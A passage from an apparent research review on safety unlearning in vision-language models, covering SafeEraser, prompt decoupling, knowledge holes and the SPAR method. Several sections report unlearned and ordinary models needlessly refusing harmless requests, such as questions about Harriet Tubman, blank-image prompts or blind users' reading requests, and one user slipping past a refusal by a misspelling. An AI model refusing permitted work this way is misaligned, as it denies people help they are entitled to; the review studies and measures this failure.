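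The picture alone can also help predict whether a case is labelled safe or unsafe. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found this in all five safety benchmarks they audited in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. In the chat part of MSSBench, each of the 578 pictures is always labelled safe or always labelled unsafe, whatever the question. A model could therefore pass by refusing every question about a dangerous scene, including a request to describe it. In MMSafeAware, another of the five, the picture and text of each unsafe pair had to be harmless on their own (*Can't See the Forest for the Trees*, 2025), yet a simple classifier using only coarse colour statistics separated the safe and unsafe cases perfectly. If a forget set has a shortcut like this, the model may learn to reject a type of picture, and a test with the same shortcut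 would not reveal the mistake.

To rule out shortcuts that use only the picture or only the text, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues arranged cases in groups of four. Each group combines a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to act and a request to describe. For example, serving spoiled food is unsafe, while describing it or serving fresh food is fine. They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers at one layer of the model, to give the unsafe case the highest score. Either shortcut can succeed in at most half of the groups. The probe succeeded in 95.8% of them on Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% on SmolVLM2-2.2B, so these models hold the information needed to distinguish the cases.

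### Ordinary words in unsafe answers

Instructions for making a poison have much the same form as instructions for making pancakes. You et al. extracted the harmless patterns from SafeEraser's unsafe answers, including patterns that cover the whole answer, such as a step-by-step solution, and short phrases like "fill A with B".

Several methods for text-only models try to penalise only the words that carry the unwanted content. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) splits each answer in the forget set into unwanted words and general ones. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) use the model's uncertainty to tell the two apart. A model can usually predict where "the" will come, but an informative word has several plausible alternatives, so the method penalises words more where the model's prediction is less certain.

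Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, define the difference by what it costs to forget a token:

$$\kappa_i = \min_\theta\big[R(\theta)-R^* + \ell_i(\theta)-\ell^{\min}\big]$$

Here $R(\theta)$ is the retain loss, $R^*$ its lowest possible value, $\ell_i$ the forget loss on token $i$, and $\ell^{\min}$ the lowest value the forget loss can take. $\kappa_i$ is close to zero if some setting of the weights forgets token $i$ without harming the retain set, and large if every setting that forgets it does harm. When $\kappa_i$ cleanly separates the two groups of tokens, training can provably identify which ones to forget without any labels.

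They tested their method on TOFU's invented authors and on RWKU, a benchmark about real people, where the words to forget are often names and dates. In the recipe from the cupboard photo, the informative words are also needed in the warning. Koh's measure would probably mark them for removal. Yüce's would protect them if the retain set contained enough warnings, but might then leave little to forget. Because both measures take the preceding words into account, a model could in principle make "ammonia" unlikely after a request for poison and keep it likely after a request for advice, but only if it could tell the two requests apart.

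### Knowledge with good and bad uses

Even if a model understands every request, harmful and harmless answers can draw on the same knowledge. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) rank removal tasks by difficulty. The influence of single training examples is the easiest to remove, followed by general knowledge spread over many documents. The hardest targets are knowledge whose safety depends on context, and abilities that arise from several harmless skills. For example, a model might work out a cyberattack from basic programming concepts that no developer would want to remove.

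The paper also argues that removal can make a model less safe, because a model that knows nothing about security flaws cannot recognise and avoid them. It does not measure how often such problems occur.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) contrasts unlearning, which removes a concept whatever the context, with safety training, which responds to context. This distinction doesn't fully hold for unlearning methods such as preference optimisation (PO), which train a model to refuse particular requests. The paper also points out that a model has to infer the context from what the user types and that users can lie, which is a problem for these methods too.

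With the cupboard photo, the first user would not even need to lie, because the warning reveals which products give off a toxic gas. A model can withhold quantities and instructions, but it cannot warn one user and keep that fact from everyone else.

### A linear example

A model with four weights shows how overlap leads to damage. Suppose that it gives each input $x$ a score,

$$w\cdot x = w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3+w_4x_4$$

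and that a higher score means a fuller answer. The four features stand for a shared pattern (such as numbered steps), harm, a harmless topic and an unrelated topic. Each is 1 if the input has it and 0 if not.

To unlearn the harmful input $x_h$, the developer takes one step of size $e$ that lowers its score. The gradient of $w\cdot x_h$ with respect to the weights is simply $x_h$, so the step is

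$$w \leftarrow w - e\,x_h$$

and the score of any input $x$ changes by $-e\,(x_h\cdot x)$. The product $x_h\cdot x$ counts the features that the two inputs have in common.

| Input | Features | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: steps for making a poison | (1, 1, 0, 0) | −2e |
| Harmless neighbour: steps for making pancakes | (1, 0, 1, 0) | −e |
| Retain example: a question about planets | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 |

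If every score starts at 2 and $e$ is 0.1, ten steps bring the harmful input's score to 0 and the pancakes' score to 1, while the planets' score stays at 2. The pancakes lose half as much as the harmful input because they share one of its two features. A developer who tests the model only on planets would see no damage. A retain loss on the planets would not help either, because it can change only the fourth weight. You et al. found a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which kept most of its general test scores while its answers to harmless tasks near the forget set became much worse.

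Adding the pancakes to the retain set restores their score, but it also restores part of the poison's. Raising the pancakes' score back by $e$ takes a step of $e/2$ along (1, 0, 1, 0), which raises the poison's score by $e/2$ because the two share part of that pattern. This effect may explain why Li and colleagues found that RMU worked better with retain texts unlike the forget set. Instructions for repairing a bicycle, which the developer did not add to the retain set, regain only half of what they lost. In SafeEraser, Chen and colleagues cover some neighbours by adding harmless questions about the same keywords and the same pictures to the retain set, but no retain set can cover every neighbour.

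A perfect unlearning step would lower only the weight on a feature that appears in harmful inputs and nowhere else. When the harm arises from a combination, there may be no such feature. Suppose a linear model has two features, a hazardous scene and a request to act. Serving spoiled food has both (1, 1), describing spoiled food has only the first (1, 0), and serving fresh food has only the second (0, 1). One step against serving spoiled food lowers its score by $2e$ and each of the other two scores by $e$. The sum of the two features still identifies the unsafe case, because only that case has both. A linear model can therefore detect a harmful combination far more easily than it can unlearn one.

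When Zhang, Qiu and colleagues encoded the picture and the request separately and joined the results, a probe still ranked the unsafe case first in 93.0% of groups on Qwen3-VL-8B and 85.9% on SmolVLM2-2.2B. Processing the two together raised these figures by only 2.8 and 7.1 points, respectively. The gain may come from a feature that represents the combination itself, but the researchers do not tie it to any particular mechanism.

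### How a real network differs

In a neural network, the weights act through many layers, so the overlap that counts is between gradients. If $s(x)$ is the score of an input and $\nabla s(x)$ its gradient with respect to the weights, a small step against $x_h$ changes the score by about

$$-e\,\nabla s(x_h)\cdot\nabla s(x)$$

In the linear model, $\nabla s(x)$ is $x$, which gives the earlier rule. In a network, two inputs that look unrelated can have overlapping gradients, and an overlap of exactly zero is unlikely because every answer uses the same weights. Strong enough unlearning can therefore also damage abilities that seem unrelated to the unsafe content. LLaVA-1.5-7B's ScienceQA score fell to 0 when Chen, Deng and colleagues raised the forget weight in gradient difference.

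The approximation holds only for small steps, because the gradients change as the weights do. Damage to neighbours is not inevitable, since a network can form a new feature during training that responds only to the harmful combination, which the four-weight model cannot do. The size of the damage is also harder to predict, because a slightly lower score may leave the most likely word unchanged, but a few more steps may change the whole answer.

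Models may also have no single "harm" feature. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues trained probes on VSCBench, another of the audited benchmarks, and tested them on MSSBench, and vice versa. The probes scored an unsafe case above a safe one between 48% and 67% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The probes may instead have learned shortcuts specific to each benchmark. Either way, a direction that marks harm in one forget set may not reliably mark it in other data.

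### Unlearning a relationship

In *Relationship-Aware Safety Unlearning for Multimodal LLMs*, Anilkumar, Vo and colleagues (2026) try to target unsafe combinations rather than their parts. They describe unsafe content as a triple of two objects and the relation between them, such as child–drinking–wine. The model should unlearn the triple but still handle an adult drinking wine or a child standing next to a bottle.

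They first draw a graph in which objects are points and relations are the lines between them. Next to the unsafe triple, they add the same relation with other objects and a different relation between the same two objects. The graph then determines the loss:

$$L = L_3 + \alpha L_2 + \beta L_1 + \delta L_4 + \gamma L_c + \lambda L_{adv}$$

$L_3$ pushes apart the picture and caption of the unsafe triple, and $L_{adv}$ does the same for reworded captions. $L_1$ protects the safe relations, $L_2$ protects the single objects, and $L_4$ protects unrelated concepts. $L_c$ keeps the model close to the original, and the Greek letters weight the terms. In the linear example, $L_1$ and $L_2$ would add the pancakes to the retain set.

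The experiment used CLIP, which encodes pictures and captions as vectors and compares them by cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Anilkumar and colleagues chose a child eating a hamburger as a stand-in for unsafe content. They reasoned that CLIP must already have learned something so harmless, so any forgetting would come from their method. They generated the training pictures and captions with Gemini models and trained CLIP with LoRA.

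| CLIP: picture and matching caption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target, reworded caption | 0.30 | −0.39 |
| Target, unusual setting | 0.25 | −0.24 |
| Target, unusual picture style | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| Single object | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| New safe relation | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| New safe object | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| New neutral relation | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The forgetting extended to a caption about a "youngster" biting into a meat patty and to a picture in the style of Van Gogh. Training with $L_3$ alone also removed the target, but it disturbed the harmless pairs most.

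The similarities of the harmless pairs changed by at most 0.06, compared with 0.49 to 0.70 for the target. But before unlearning, the similarities of all seven pairs lay between 0.22 and 0.32, so a shift of 0.06 is more than half of that range. CLIP classifies pictures by comparing these similarities, so such a shift could affect its results, but the researchers left tests of classification and image search for later work. The harmless examples they describe are a happy child, a hamburger, people drinking coffee and the Eiffel Tower. An adult eating a hamburger, or a child sitting next to one, would have been a harder test.

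CLIP also does not generate text, so the experiment does not show how a model such as LLaVA-1.5 would answer questions with the edited encoder. Developers would have to list the unsafe triples. Anilkumar and colleagues suggest arranging concepts in a hierarchy, so that forgetting "child drinking wine" would also cover "toddler drinking beer", but they have not built this yet.

The method is best suited to harm that is visible in a picture. It would not help much with the cupboard photo, because the recipe and the warning contain the same triple (bleach, mixed with, ammonia).

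## How often do unlearned models refuse harmless questions?

The main evidence comes from the SafeEraser benchmark by Chen and colleagues. They gave unlearned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B questions from the forget set together with harmless pictures, and the models failed to answer any of them properly. An extra training term cut the failures to about 30%. But these figures count nonsensical answers as well as refusals, and some of the questions treated as harmless ask for harmful things.

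### The pictures and questions in SafeEraser

SafeEraser contains 3,000 pictures and 28,800 question-answer pairs. It covers six categories of harm: illegal activity, violence, hate speech, weapons, privacy and sex. Each category has ten keywords, such as "drunk driving" or "nuclear weaponry", and each keyword has 40 pictures from web searches or the image generator Stable Diffusion. That makes 2,400 harmful pictures, and the other 600 are harmless.

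The question-answer pairs form three sets of 9,600. For the forget set, the researchers wrote some harmful questions for each category, had GPT-4o rephrase them, and combined them with the harmful pictures. The questions reveal little about the picture. A typical one is how to make the item shown, described only as something that can hurt people, so the same question would fit a knife or a bomb.

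The retain set contains harmless questions about the same keywords and pictures, such as why people shouldn't drink before driving or what a person in the picture is wearing.

The prompt decouple set pairs the questions from the forget set with harmless pictures. To find these pictures, the researchers chose a safe counterpart for each harmful keyword. The original model generated the answers, as it did for the retain set.

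Chen and colleagues also use these combinations to calculate the safe answer refusal rate (SARR), the share of forget-set questions that the model refuses to answer when the picture is harmless. In the cupboard example, this tests whether a model that refuses to answer "How do I mix these?" for bleach and ammonia also refuses for flour and eggs.

### Safe on paper, useless on harmless pictures

The researchers unlearned LLaVA-1.5-7B with gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and preference optimisation (PO).

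| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ASR | Refusal rate on unsafe requests | SARR | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.1% | 10.3% | 0% | 64.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 15.3 |
| Gradient difference | 2.7% | 0.0% | 100% | 26.1 |
| KL minimisation | 2.7% | 0.0% | 100% | 37.7 |
| PO | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 63.7 |

Every method brought the ASR close to zero but raised the SARR from 0% to 100%. Results were similar for the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, with a SARR of at least 98.6%.

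The last column shows the average score on tests that ask ordinary questions about pictures. PO lost only 0.7 points here, so a developer who checked the ASR, the refusal rate and this average would have thought the result nearly perfect.

Gradient ascent did even worse than its score of 15.3 in the main table indicates. Its only substantial score was 50.5 on POPE, a yes-or-no test about which objects are in a picture, where guessing gives about 50. The paper's appendix lists eight scores for each model, which average 6.5 after gradient ascent and 59.1 for the original model. The main table must therefore select or weight the scores differently, or contain errors. The methods rank in the same order either way.

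### Rejecting the question

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to reject the questions without forgetting the harmful knowledge. The training data make this likely. In training, questions such as "explain how to make this item" always came with a harmful picture and an answer to suppress, while the harmless questions in the retain set were worded differently. The models could therefore tell the two sets apart by wording alone.

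The test on new requests cannot show whether a model has lost the unsafe knowledge or only learned to reject familiar wording. The researchers held back part of the forget set, and after unlearning, the attack success rate (ASR) on it was between 0% and 1.6%, which they take as a sign of strong generalisation. But many of the questions are rewordings of one another. Of the 17 sample questions in the paper, three ask for hurtful remarks about a group of people in almost the same terms. The paper does not mention keeping any keyword or type of question out of training.

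A SARR of 100% shows that the models react to the wording. It doesn't show whether the harmful knowledge is still there, because a model could lose the knowledge and still reject the wording. A better test is to ask for the same knowledge in a different way. Chen and colleagues tried four attacks on the models unlearned with gradient difference and KL minimisation. They put the request into a film dialogue, placed ten unrelated questions and answers before it, rewrote it as a poem, or added the keyword to the picture as text.

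Only the poem changes the wording of the question, and it led to unsafe answers in 4.4% of cases after gradient difference and 4.2% after KL minimisation. If these models had rejected only the original wording, the poem should have led to far more unsafe answers. However, both methods had also damaged the models' general abilities, so the models may have answered the poems with nonsense. The diagnosis is most plausible for PO, because it kept the model's other abilities, but the paper gives no attack results for it.

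*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a clearer case of a model keeping knowledge that it can no longer reach from a picture. The study retested nine unlearning methods on vision-language models, using questions about the same concepts in pictures and in text. After RMU, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 2.48 on classification questions with a picture and 83.91 on the text versions.

### The prompt decouple loss

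If the model relies on the wording because the wording always gives the right answer, the remedy is to make it unreliable. The prompt decouple loss does this by adding the prompt decouple set to the training data:

$$L = -\alpha\,L(D_F,\theta) + \beta\,L(D_R,\theta) + \gamma\,L(D_{PD},\theta)$$

Here $D_{PD}$ is the prompt decouple set, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The first two terms come from gradient difference, and the new one is the ordinary training loss on harmless examples. The same question now appears with a harmful picture in one set and a harmless picture in another, so the model has to use the picture to get both right.

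With this term, the SARR fell to between 28.0% and 30.3% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and between 27.3% and 32.3% on the 13B model, depending on the method. PO still made the 7B model refuse at least 99.7% of unsafe requests. The average score on general-ability benchmarks also recovered, from 26.1 to 50.7 for gradient difference and from 37.7 to 58.3 for KL minimisation.

The ASR stayed low on average but rose in one category. With KL minimisation, the 7B model's ASR on held-back hate speech requests went from 7.3% to 21.1%. This trade-off is expected when harmless examples share wording with harmful ones.

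The repair also depends on the forget weight. At the highest value Chen and colleagues tried, SARR returned to 100% for both gradient difference and KL minimisation.

The paper's abstract reports a 79.5% reduction in SARR, which does not match the paper's own results. Across the two models and four methods, the largest fall is 72.7 percentage points and the average is 70.4. SARR started at or near 100%, so the relative reductions are about the same. Chen and colleagues kept the 79.5% figure in the version published in July 2025.

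A more serious limit is that a model can have a low SARR and still answer most other harmless questions badly. With the prompt decouple loss, gradient ascent's SARR fell to 28.5%, in line with the other methods, but GPT-4o rated that model's answers to the retain-set questions at 2 out of 100. Gradient ascent uses no retain set, so the prompt decouple set was its only harmless training data, and the model recovered on questions of that kind and hardly any others. The SARR test may also have reused pairs from training, because the paper describes a separate test portion for the forget set but none for the prompt decouple set.

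### What counts as a refusal

After gradient ascent, the model refused none of the unsafe requests but had a SARR of 100%. This is possible because GPT-4o judged the two scores by different rules. For the refusal rate, it checked whether the response began like a refusal. For SARR, it checked whether the response was a normal and meaningful answer, so it counted nonsense such as "away away away" as well as refusals.

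SARR therefore counts all failures to answer, not only refusals. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL minimisation produced no refusals when these questions came with harmful pictures, so most of their failures on harmless pictures were probably nonsense too. Only PO's 100% is likely to consist of refusals. The difference matters for repairs because a model that refuses may still be able to answer, while one that produces nonsense may have lost that ability.

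The VLGuard benchmark counts a response as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a fixed list. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) points out that the list includes "self-care" and "harm reduction", which also occur in helpful answers, so the resulting rates are upper limits on how often models needlessly refuse.

### Why about 30% remained

The prompt decouple loss left very different failure rates in the six categories, while the choice of unlearning method made little difference.

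| Category | SARR of LLaVA-1.5-7B with the prompt decouple loss, lowest to highest of four methods |
|---|---|
| Sex | 2.0–9.5% |
| Violence | 12.5–17.3% |
| Weapons | 26.0–30.3% |
| Hate speech | 28.3–38.7% |
| Illegal activity | 34.5–40.3% |
| Privacy | 60.0–61.3% |

In the privacy category, a method that trains refusals and one that produces nonsense scored within about a percentage point of each other. This suggests that much of the remainder comes from the test questions. Some of them are not harmless, because changing the picture does not always remove the harm. One of the paper's examples pairs a picture of a woman running beside a lake with a request for inappropriate comments that might affect the people in the picture. Declining is the right response, but it counts as a failure under SARR.

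*SineProject* (Garg, Saratchandran and Lucey, 2025) checked how many refusals were justified. Its method limits how far unlearning can change each weight in the connecting module, and lowered SARR on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 30.3% to 25.8%. The three researchers then judged 300 questions without knowing which model had given which response. They considered 87.3% of refusals inappropriate when only the baseline (PO with prompt decoupling) refused, and 76% appropriate when both models refused.

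If these shares held for all the questions behind SARR, and the baseline also refused everything the new method refused, only about 10 of the baseline's 30 percentage points would be needless refusals. This estimate is shaky because the researchers were judging their own method, and because they say they drew the questions from the retain set, although one of their published examples asks for inappropriate comments. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they also describe the prompt decouple loss as treating text-only examples and examples with pictures separately.

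The needless refusals that did occur were clear mistakes. When asked "Who was Harriet Tubman?", the baseline responded with an apology and a warning that answering could lead to harmful information. It gave a similar response when asked what the person in the foreground of a photo was holding (a mobile phone).

Other vision-language models also refuse many harmless questions after unlearning. Garg and colleagues applied PO with prompt decoupling to five models besides LLaVA-1.5 and measured SARRs from 31.2% on LLaVA-1.6 to 37.8% on Qwen-VL. Shorter training might reduce these refusals. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, they found that SARR rose from 24.8% after three passes through the data to 30.3% after seven. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, two passes of PO were enough to make the model refuse nearly all unsafe requests.

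### What needless refusals cost users

No study has yet measured how these refusals affect the users of an unlearned model, but there is evidence from ordinary vision-language models. Some of the people who depend most on these models are blind. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used VisionPal, an app that describes photos and answers questions about them. The app declined 59 of their 549 questions. It declined 28 of the 156 requests to read text or graphics, mostly because it classed the content as sensitive.

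Such a refusal is a nuisance for a sighted user, but a blind user who wants to read a private letter may have to show it to someone else. The refusals were also hard to predict. The app read out a letter with details of one participant's salary but would not read similar details for another. One participant got past a refusal by accidentally misspelling the request. Wrong answers were a bigger problem overall, since 122 responses contained false information and participants at least knew when the app had refused.

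SafeEraser's general benchmarks include VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about their own photos. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on it rose from 49.6 to 52.8 after unlearning with PO. The damage seems to have been worst for questions that resemble the forget set, so it would mostly affect people who ask about sensitive subjects.

Ordinary models show the same uneven pattern. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white picture to text requests that made sense without it. They used 100 neutral requests and 100 that sound risky but are harmless, all about deception or harassment.

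| Refusal rate, without and with a blank picture | Neutral requests | Harmless requests that sound risky |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% |

A test with only neutral requests would have missed most of these unnecessary refusals. The blank picture also lowered attack success on harmful requests by 5 to 18 percentage points. But it contained no information about the request, so the models were refusing people for something unrelated to what they had asked. Three open models did not show the effect at all.

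Refusals can also depend on who is in the picture. *VISTA* (2026) compared responses to pictures of people from five demographic groups. Qwen2-VL refused in 50.8% of cases for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. Many of its refusals included the reason that one should not judge by appearance. That may be a good reason to decline some questions, but it does not explain the gap between the groups. LLaVA-1.5 refused in at most 1.4% of cases for any group. Training it to refuse could introduce a similar gap between groups, which an average refusal rate would not show.

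Fewer refusals are not always better. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 models to describe pictures that contained a written instruction. When the instruction was harmful, GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the time and GPT-5 only 2.8%. When it was harmless, both refused less than 1% of the time. But the researchers wanted a "safe completion", which describes the picture and warns about the danger without spreading the harmful content. GPT-5 did this in 2.2% of cases, and the best model, GPT-5-Nano, in 12.9%.

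Their refusal rate seems to include safe completions, since the human comparison group scored 100% on both measures. Most of GPT-5-Nano's refusals (14.5%) may therefore have been good responses, while almost none of GPT-4.1's were. For the second user of the cupboard photo, a safe completion would name the products that must never be mixed and explain the danger. PO trains a model to answer forget-set requests with apologies from a fixed list, so its training examples for those requests include no safe completions.

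## What damage do standard capability tests miss?

General benchmarks can miss severe damage to harmless abilities that resemble the unlearned content. When You and colleagues used RMU to remove unsafe content from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model's score on MM-Vet, a general test of answering questions about pictures, rose from 23.80 to 25.32. But on harmless tasks that reuse the patterns of unsafe answers, its answer-quality score fell from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10.

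Standard capability tests can miss knowledge holes, where the model can no longer handle harmless inputs that lie close to the forget set in its internal representation. The term comes from research on text-only models.

### Knowledge holes in text-only models

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looked for questions that a model answers well before unlearning and badly afterwards. A question counted only if it was well formed and the forget set did not contain its answer.

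They found these questions in two ways. First, a language model wrote harmless questions from keywords in the forget set. If a forget example explained how to mix two substances into a bomb, the new question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Second, they trained Llama-2-7B to search for failures, giving it the highest reward when it wrote a valid question and the unlearned model answered with gibberish.

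| Zephyr-7B | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| MT-Bench (open questions, out of 10) | 7.26 | 6.96 |
| Questions from keywords (out of 10) | 7.85 | 4.50 |
| Questions from the search (out of 10) | 7.75 | 1.04 |

After unlearning, the model got the lowest possible mark on 98.7% of the questions from the search. That figure doesn't show how often the model fails in general, because the search kept only questions that had already made it fail. The keyword questions are a better guide to how common the damage is, since they weren't chosen for causing failures. The model got the lowest mark on 45.7% of them, though only 105 were left after filtering. KL minimisation did worse on another model, Mistral-7B, which got the lowest mark on 75.2% of the keyword questions even though its MMLU score fell by only 1.9 points.

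Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how far such damage spreads. They took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions, ranked Wikipedia articles by their similarity to each topic, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write roughly 353,000 multiple-choice questions on those articles. They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B. Accuracy fell most on questions closest to the target with every method, although gradient difference caused a steep drop at all distances. An earlier study had scored the same unlearned models on MMLU and reported only minimal losses.

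The models also did much better on questions closely related to the WMDP questions than on the WMDP questions themselves, even when both tested the same topic. Unlearning can therefore damage a wide range of harmless knowledge and still leave much of the targeted knowledge in place.

### Moving a harmful pattern to a harmless topic

You et al. tested whether vision-language models have the same problem. They took their forget set from SafeEraser and wrote 800 test requests, or probes, based on unsafe answers in that set.

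To write each probe, GPT-4o first replaced the dangerous content in an unsafe answer with blanks, then used the resulting template to write a request about a harmless topic. Instructions for making a poisonous gas from the products in the cupboard photo might become "mix [item A] with [item B]", and then a request about pancake batter.

There were four types of probe:

- **Whole template.** The model has to explain how to organise an event, using an introduction and numbered steps copied from the form of an unsafe answer.
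- **Short phrases.** The model has to explain how to bake a cake, using fragments such as "tightly into".
- **Continuation.** The user has already mixed baking soda with citric acid and packed the powder into a round mould, and asks for the remaining steps.
- **More examples.** The user has tried to open a stuck jar by hitting the lid with a wooden spoon and prying it with a butter knife, and asks for other methods.

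Each type had 100 probes with an explicit instruction to follow the format and 100 without. To stop GPT-4o from repeatedly writing recipes, the researchers gave it random combinations of 15 subject areas and 10 kinds of task. They also checked every probe by hand.

Each model answered each probe three times, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. In a small check, GPT-4o agreed with people more than 95% of the time on whether an answer was unsafe or a refusal. The researchers report no such check for the quality ratings.

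### Good benchmark scores, poor answers

The general benchmarks were MM-Vet and two that SafeEraser also uses, POPE and VizWiz.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ASR | MM-Vet | POPE | VizWiz | Refusal rate on probes | Answer quality on probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.0% | 23.80 | 84.70 | 39.56 | 1.3% | 7.17 |
| KL minimisation | 60.3% | 24.19 | 84.21 | 42.70 | 0.8% | 2.85 |
| NPO | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
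| PO | 5.4% | 23.39 | 82.64 | 29.13 | 32.5% | 3.96 |
| RMU | 0% | 25.32 | 84.54 | 31.69 | 2.9% | 1.47 |

After RMU, the model refused few probes, so most of its bad answers must have been irrelevant, incomplete or nonsensical. After PO, it refused about a third of the probes. Those refusals explain only part of PO's fall in quality, because even if every refusal got the lowest mark, the other answers would average only about 5.4.

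KL minimisation damaged the answers while barely reducing the ASR. This contradicts You and colleagues' summary, which states that all four methods cut the ASR to less than a tenth of its original level. They also write that the methods kept the model's general abilities, but NPO scored zero on all three benchmarks. Their abstract gives the answer quality remaining after standard methods as below 50%, but PO kept 55%. Only RMU and PO fit the paper's main claim that the methods forget successfully and score well on benchmarks but cause damage that the benchmarks miss.

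NPO's collapse is weak evidence against the method. You et al. set $\beta$ to 0.1, which makes NPO behave much like gradient ascent. When an unsafe answer has become 100 times less likely, the push against it still has 77% of its initial strength. The NPO loss in their appendix also has no retain term, and neither does their PO loss. If they trained with these losses as written, both methods had less protection than usual against losing general capabilities.

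Learning-rate tuning could also change the comparison between RMU and KL minimisation. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* tested the removal of real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits from LLaVA-1.5-7B. RMU did better at a learning rate of 0.00001 and KL minimisation at 0.00005. You et al. used 0.00005 for both.

### Why the benchmarks miss it

RMU's higher MM-Vet score does not show that the model improved. *MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has only 218 questions, and GPT-4 marks each answer from 0 to 1. A gain of 1.52 points is therefore worth about three correct answers, and GPT-4's marks also vary slightly from run to run. The starting score may also be wrong. *MM-Vet* lists 23.8 for the older LLaVA-7B, and You and colleagues give the same figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B. This could be a coincidence, but if You and colleagues copied the wrong model's score, RMU's effect on MM-Vet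 is unknown.

The VizWiz score fell by 20% after RMU and 26% after PO, which would have warned a developer who checked it. But it greatly understated the damage from RMU, which cut answer quality on the probes by 79%. VizWiz is also an unreliable warning, because the same model's score rose after PO in the SafeEraser experiments.

Other benchmark figures in the paper are doubtful. On a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, KL minimisation and PO have identical scores on both POPE (80.38) and VizWiz (42.50), although they scored 7.13 and 2.67 for answer quality on the probes. This match is unlikely unless someone copied the benchmark scores by mistake. The probe results don't depend on these figures.

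One explanation for the gap is that unlearning penalises ordinary patterns along with the unsafe content, as in the four-weight example. *CUSE* (2026) estimates that only about 20% of the tokens in an answer depend strongly on the information to be removed. The rest mostly describe the picture or keep the language fluent.

Answer length may also matter. POPE requires only a yes or no, and VizWiz mostly a few words, while the probes require several steps. A model that can still recognise a chair may be unable to write a coherent page of instructions. You et al. did not compare the probes with equally long answers unrelated to the forget set. Ko et al.'s results suggest that length is not the whole explanation, because Zephyr-7B kept most of its score on the open questions in MT-Bench.

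Unlearning can damage a model's knowledge of related subjects as much as its knowledge of the target. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with text questions and scored its written answers by their overlap with the correct ones. NPO lowered the score from 70.5 to 22.8 for the people and things the model was supposed to forget, and from 68.8 to 23.5 for others of the same kinds that it was supposed to remember.

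### Repairing the damage afterwards

The simplest repair is to train the unlearned model on the questions it now fails. Ko and colleagues tried this on Mistral-7B after applying LLMU, an unlearning method that combines gradient ascent with training on unrelated answers. Ordinary training raised the model's score on keyword questions from 3.5 to 7.5, but it also raised the share of harmful answers to forget-set requests from 0% to 10%. With a KL loss instead, that share rose to 90%.

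They also added the questions the model had failed to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers stayed at zero, but the damage moved to different questions, and each new search found some that the model answered with gibberish.

### How SPAR tries to prevent it

Selective Protection with Anchored Regularization (SPAR), a method by You et al., instead tries to protect ordinary patterns during unlearning. It adds a filter and a training task to RMU.

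The filter needs a reference model. To make one, the researchers fine-tune the original model on the retain set and then freeze its weights. They run it on an unsafe example and collect the vectors for the answer's tokens at one layer. These vectors form the rows of a matrix $H_{\text{ref}}$, which singular value decomposition splits into three factors:

$$H_{\text{ref}} = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the token vectors lies along them. SPAR keeps the first two, $v_1$ and $v_2$. It is based on the assumption that these directions carry patterns shared by many tokens, such as grammar, and that later directions carry the specific content.

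The model in training then processes the same example. SPAR takes its vector $h_j$ for each answer token $j$ and subtracts the part that lies along the two directions:

$$\tilde h_j = h_j - \sum_{r=1}^{2} w_{j,r}\,(h_j\cdot v_r)\,v_r$$

The weight $w_{j,r}$ runs from 0 to 1 and is highest for the tokens that point most strongly along $v_r$. Suppose a token's vector is (3, 4) and the pattern direction is (1, 0). With a weight of 1, the filtered vector is (0, 4), and with a weight of 0.5 it is (1.5, 4).

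RMU's forget loss then acts on $\tilde h_j$ instead of $h_j$. It still pushes the remaining content towards a random target, but has little or no effect on the part that the filter removed.

The practice exercise uses the unsafe examples again, but with the content words masked and the picture replaced by a blank one. The model learns to predict the other words:

$$L_{\text{practice}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\log p_\theta(a_t\mid a_{<t},\tilde x,\tilde I)$$

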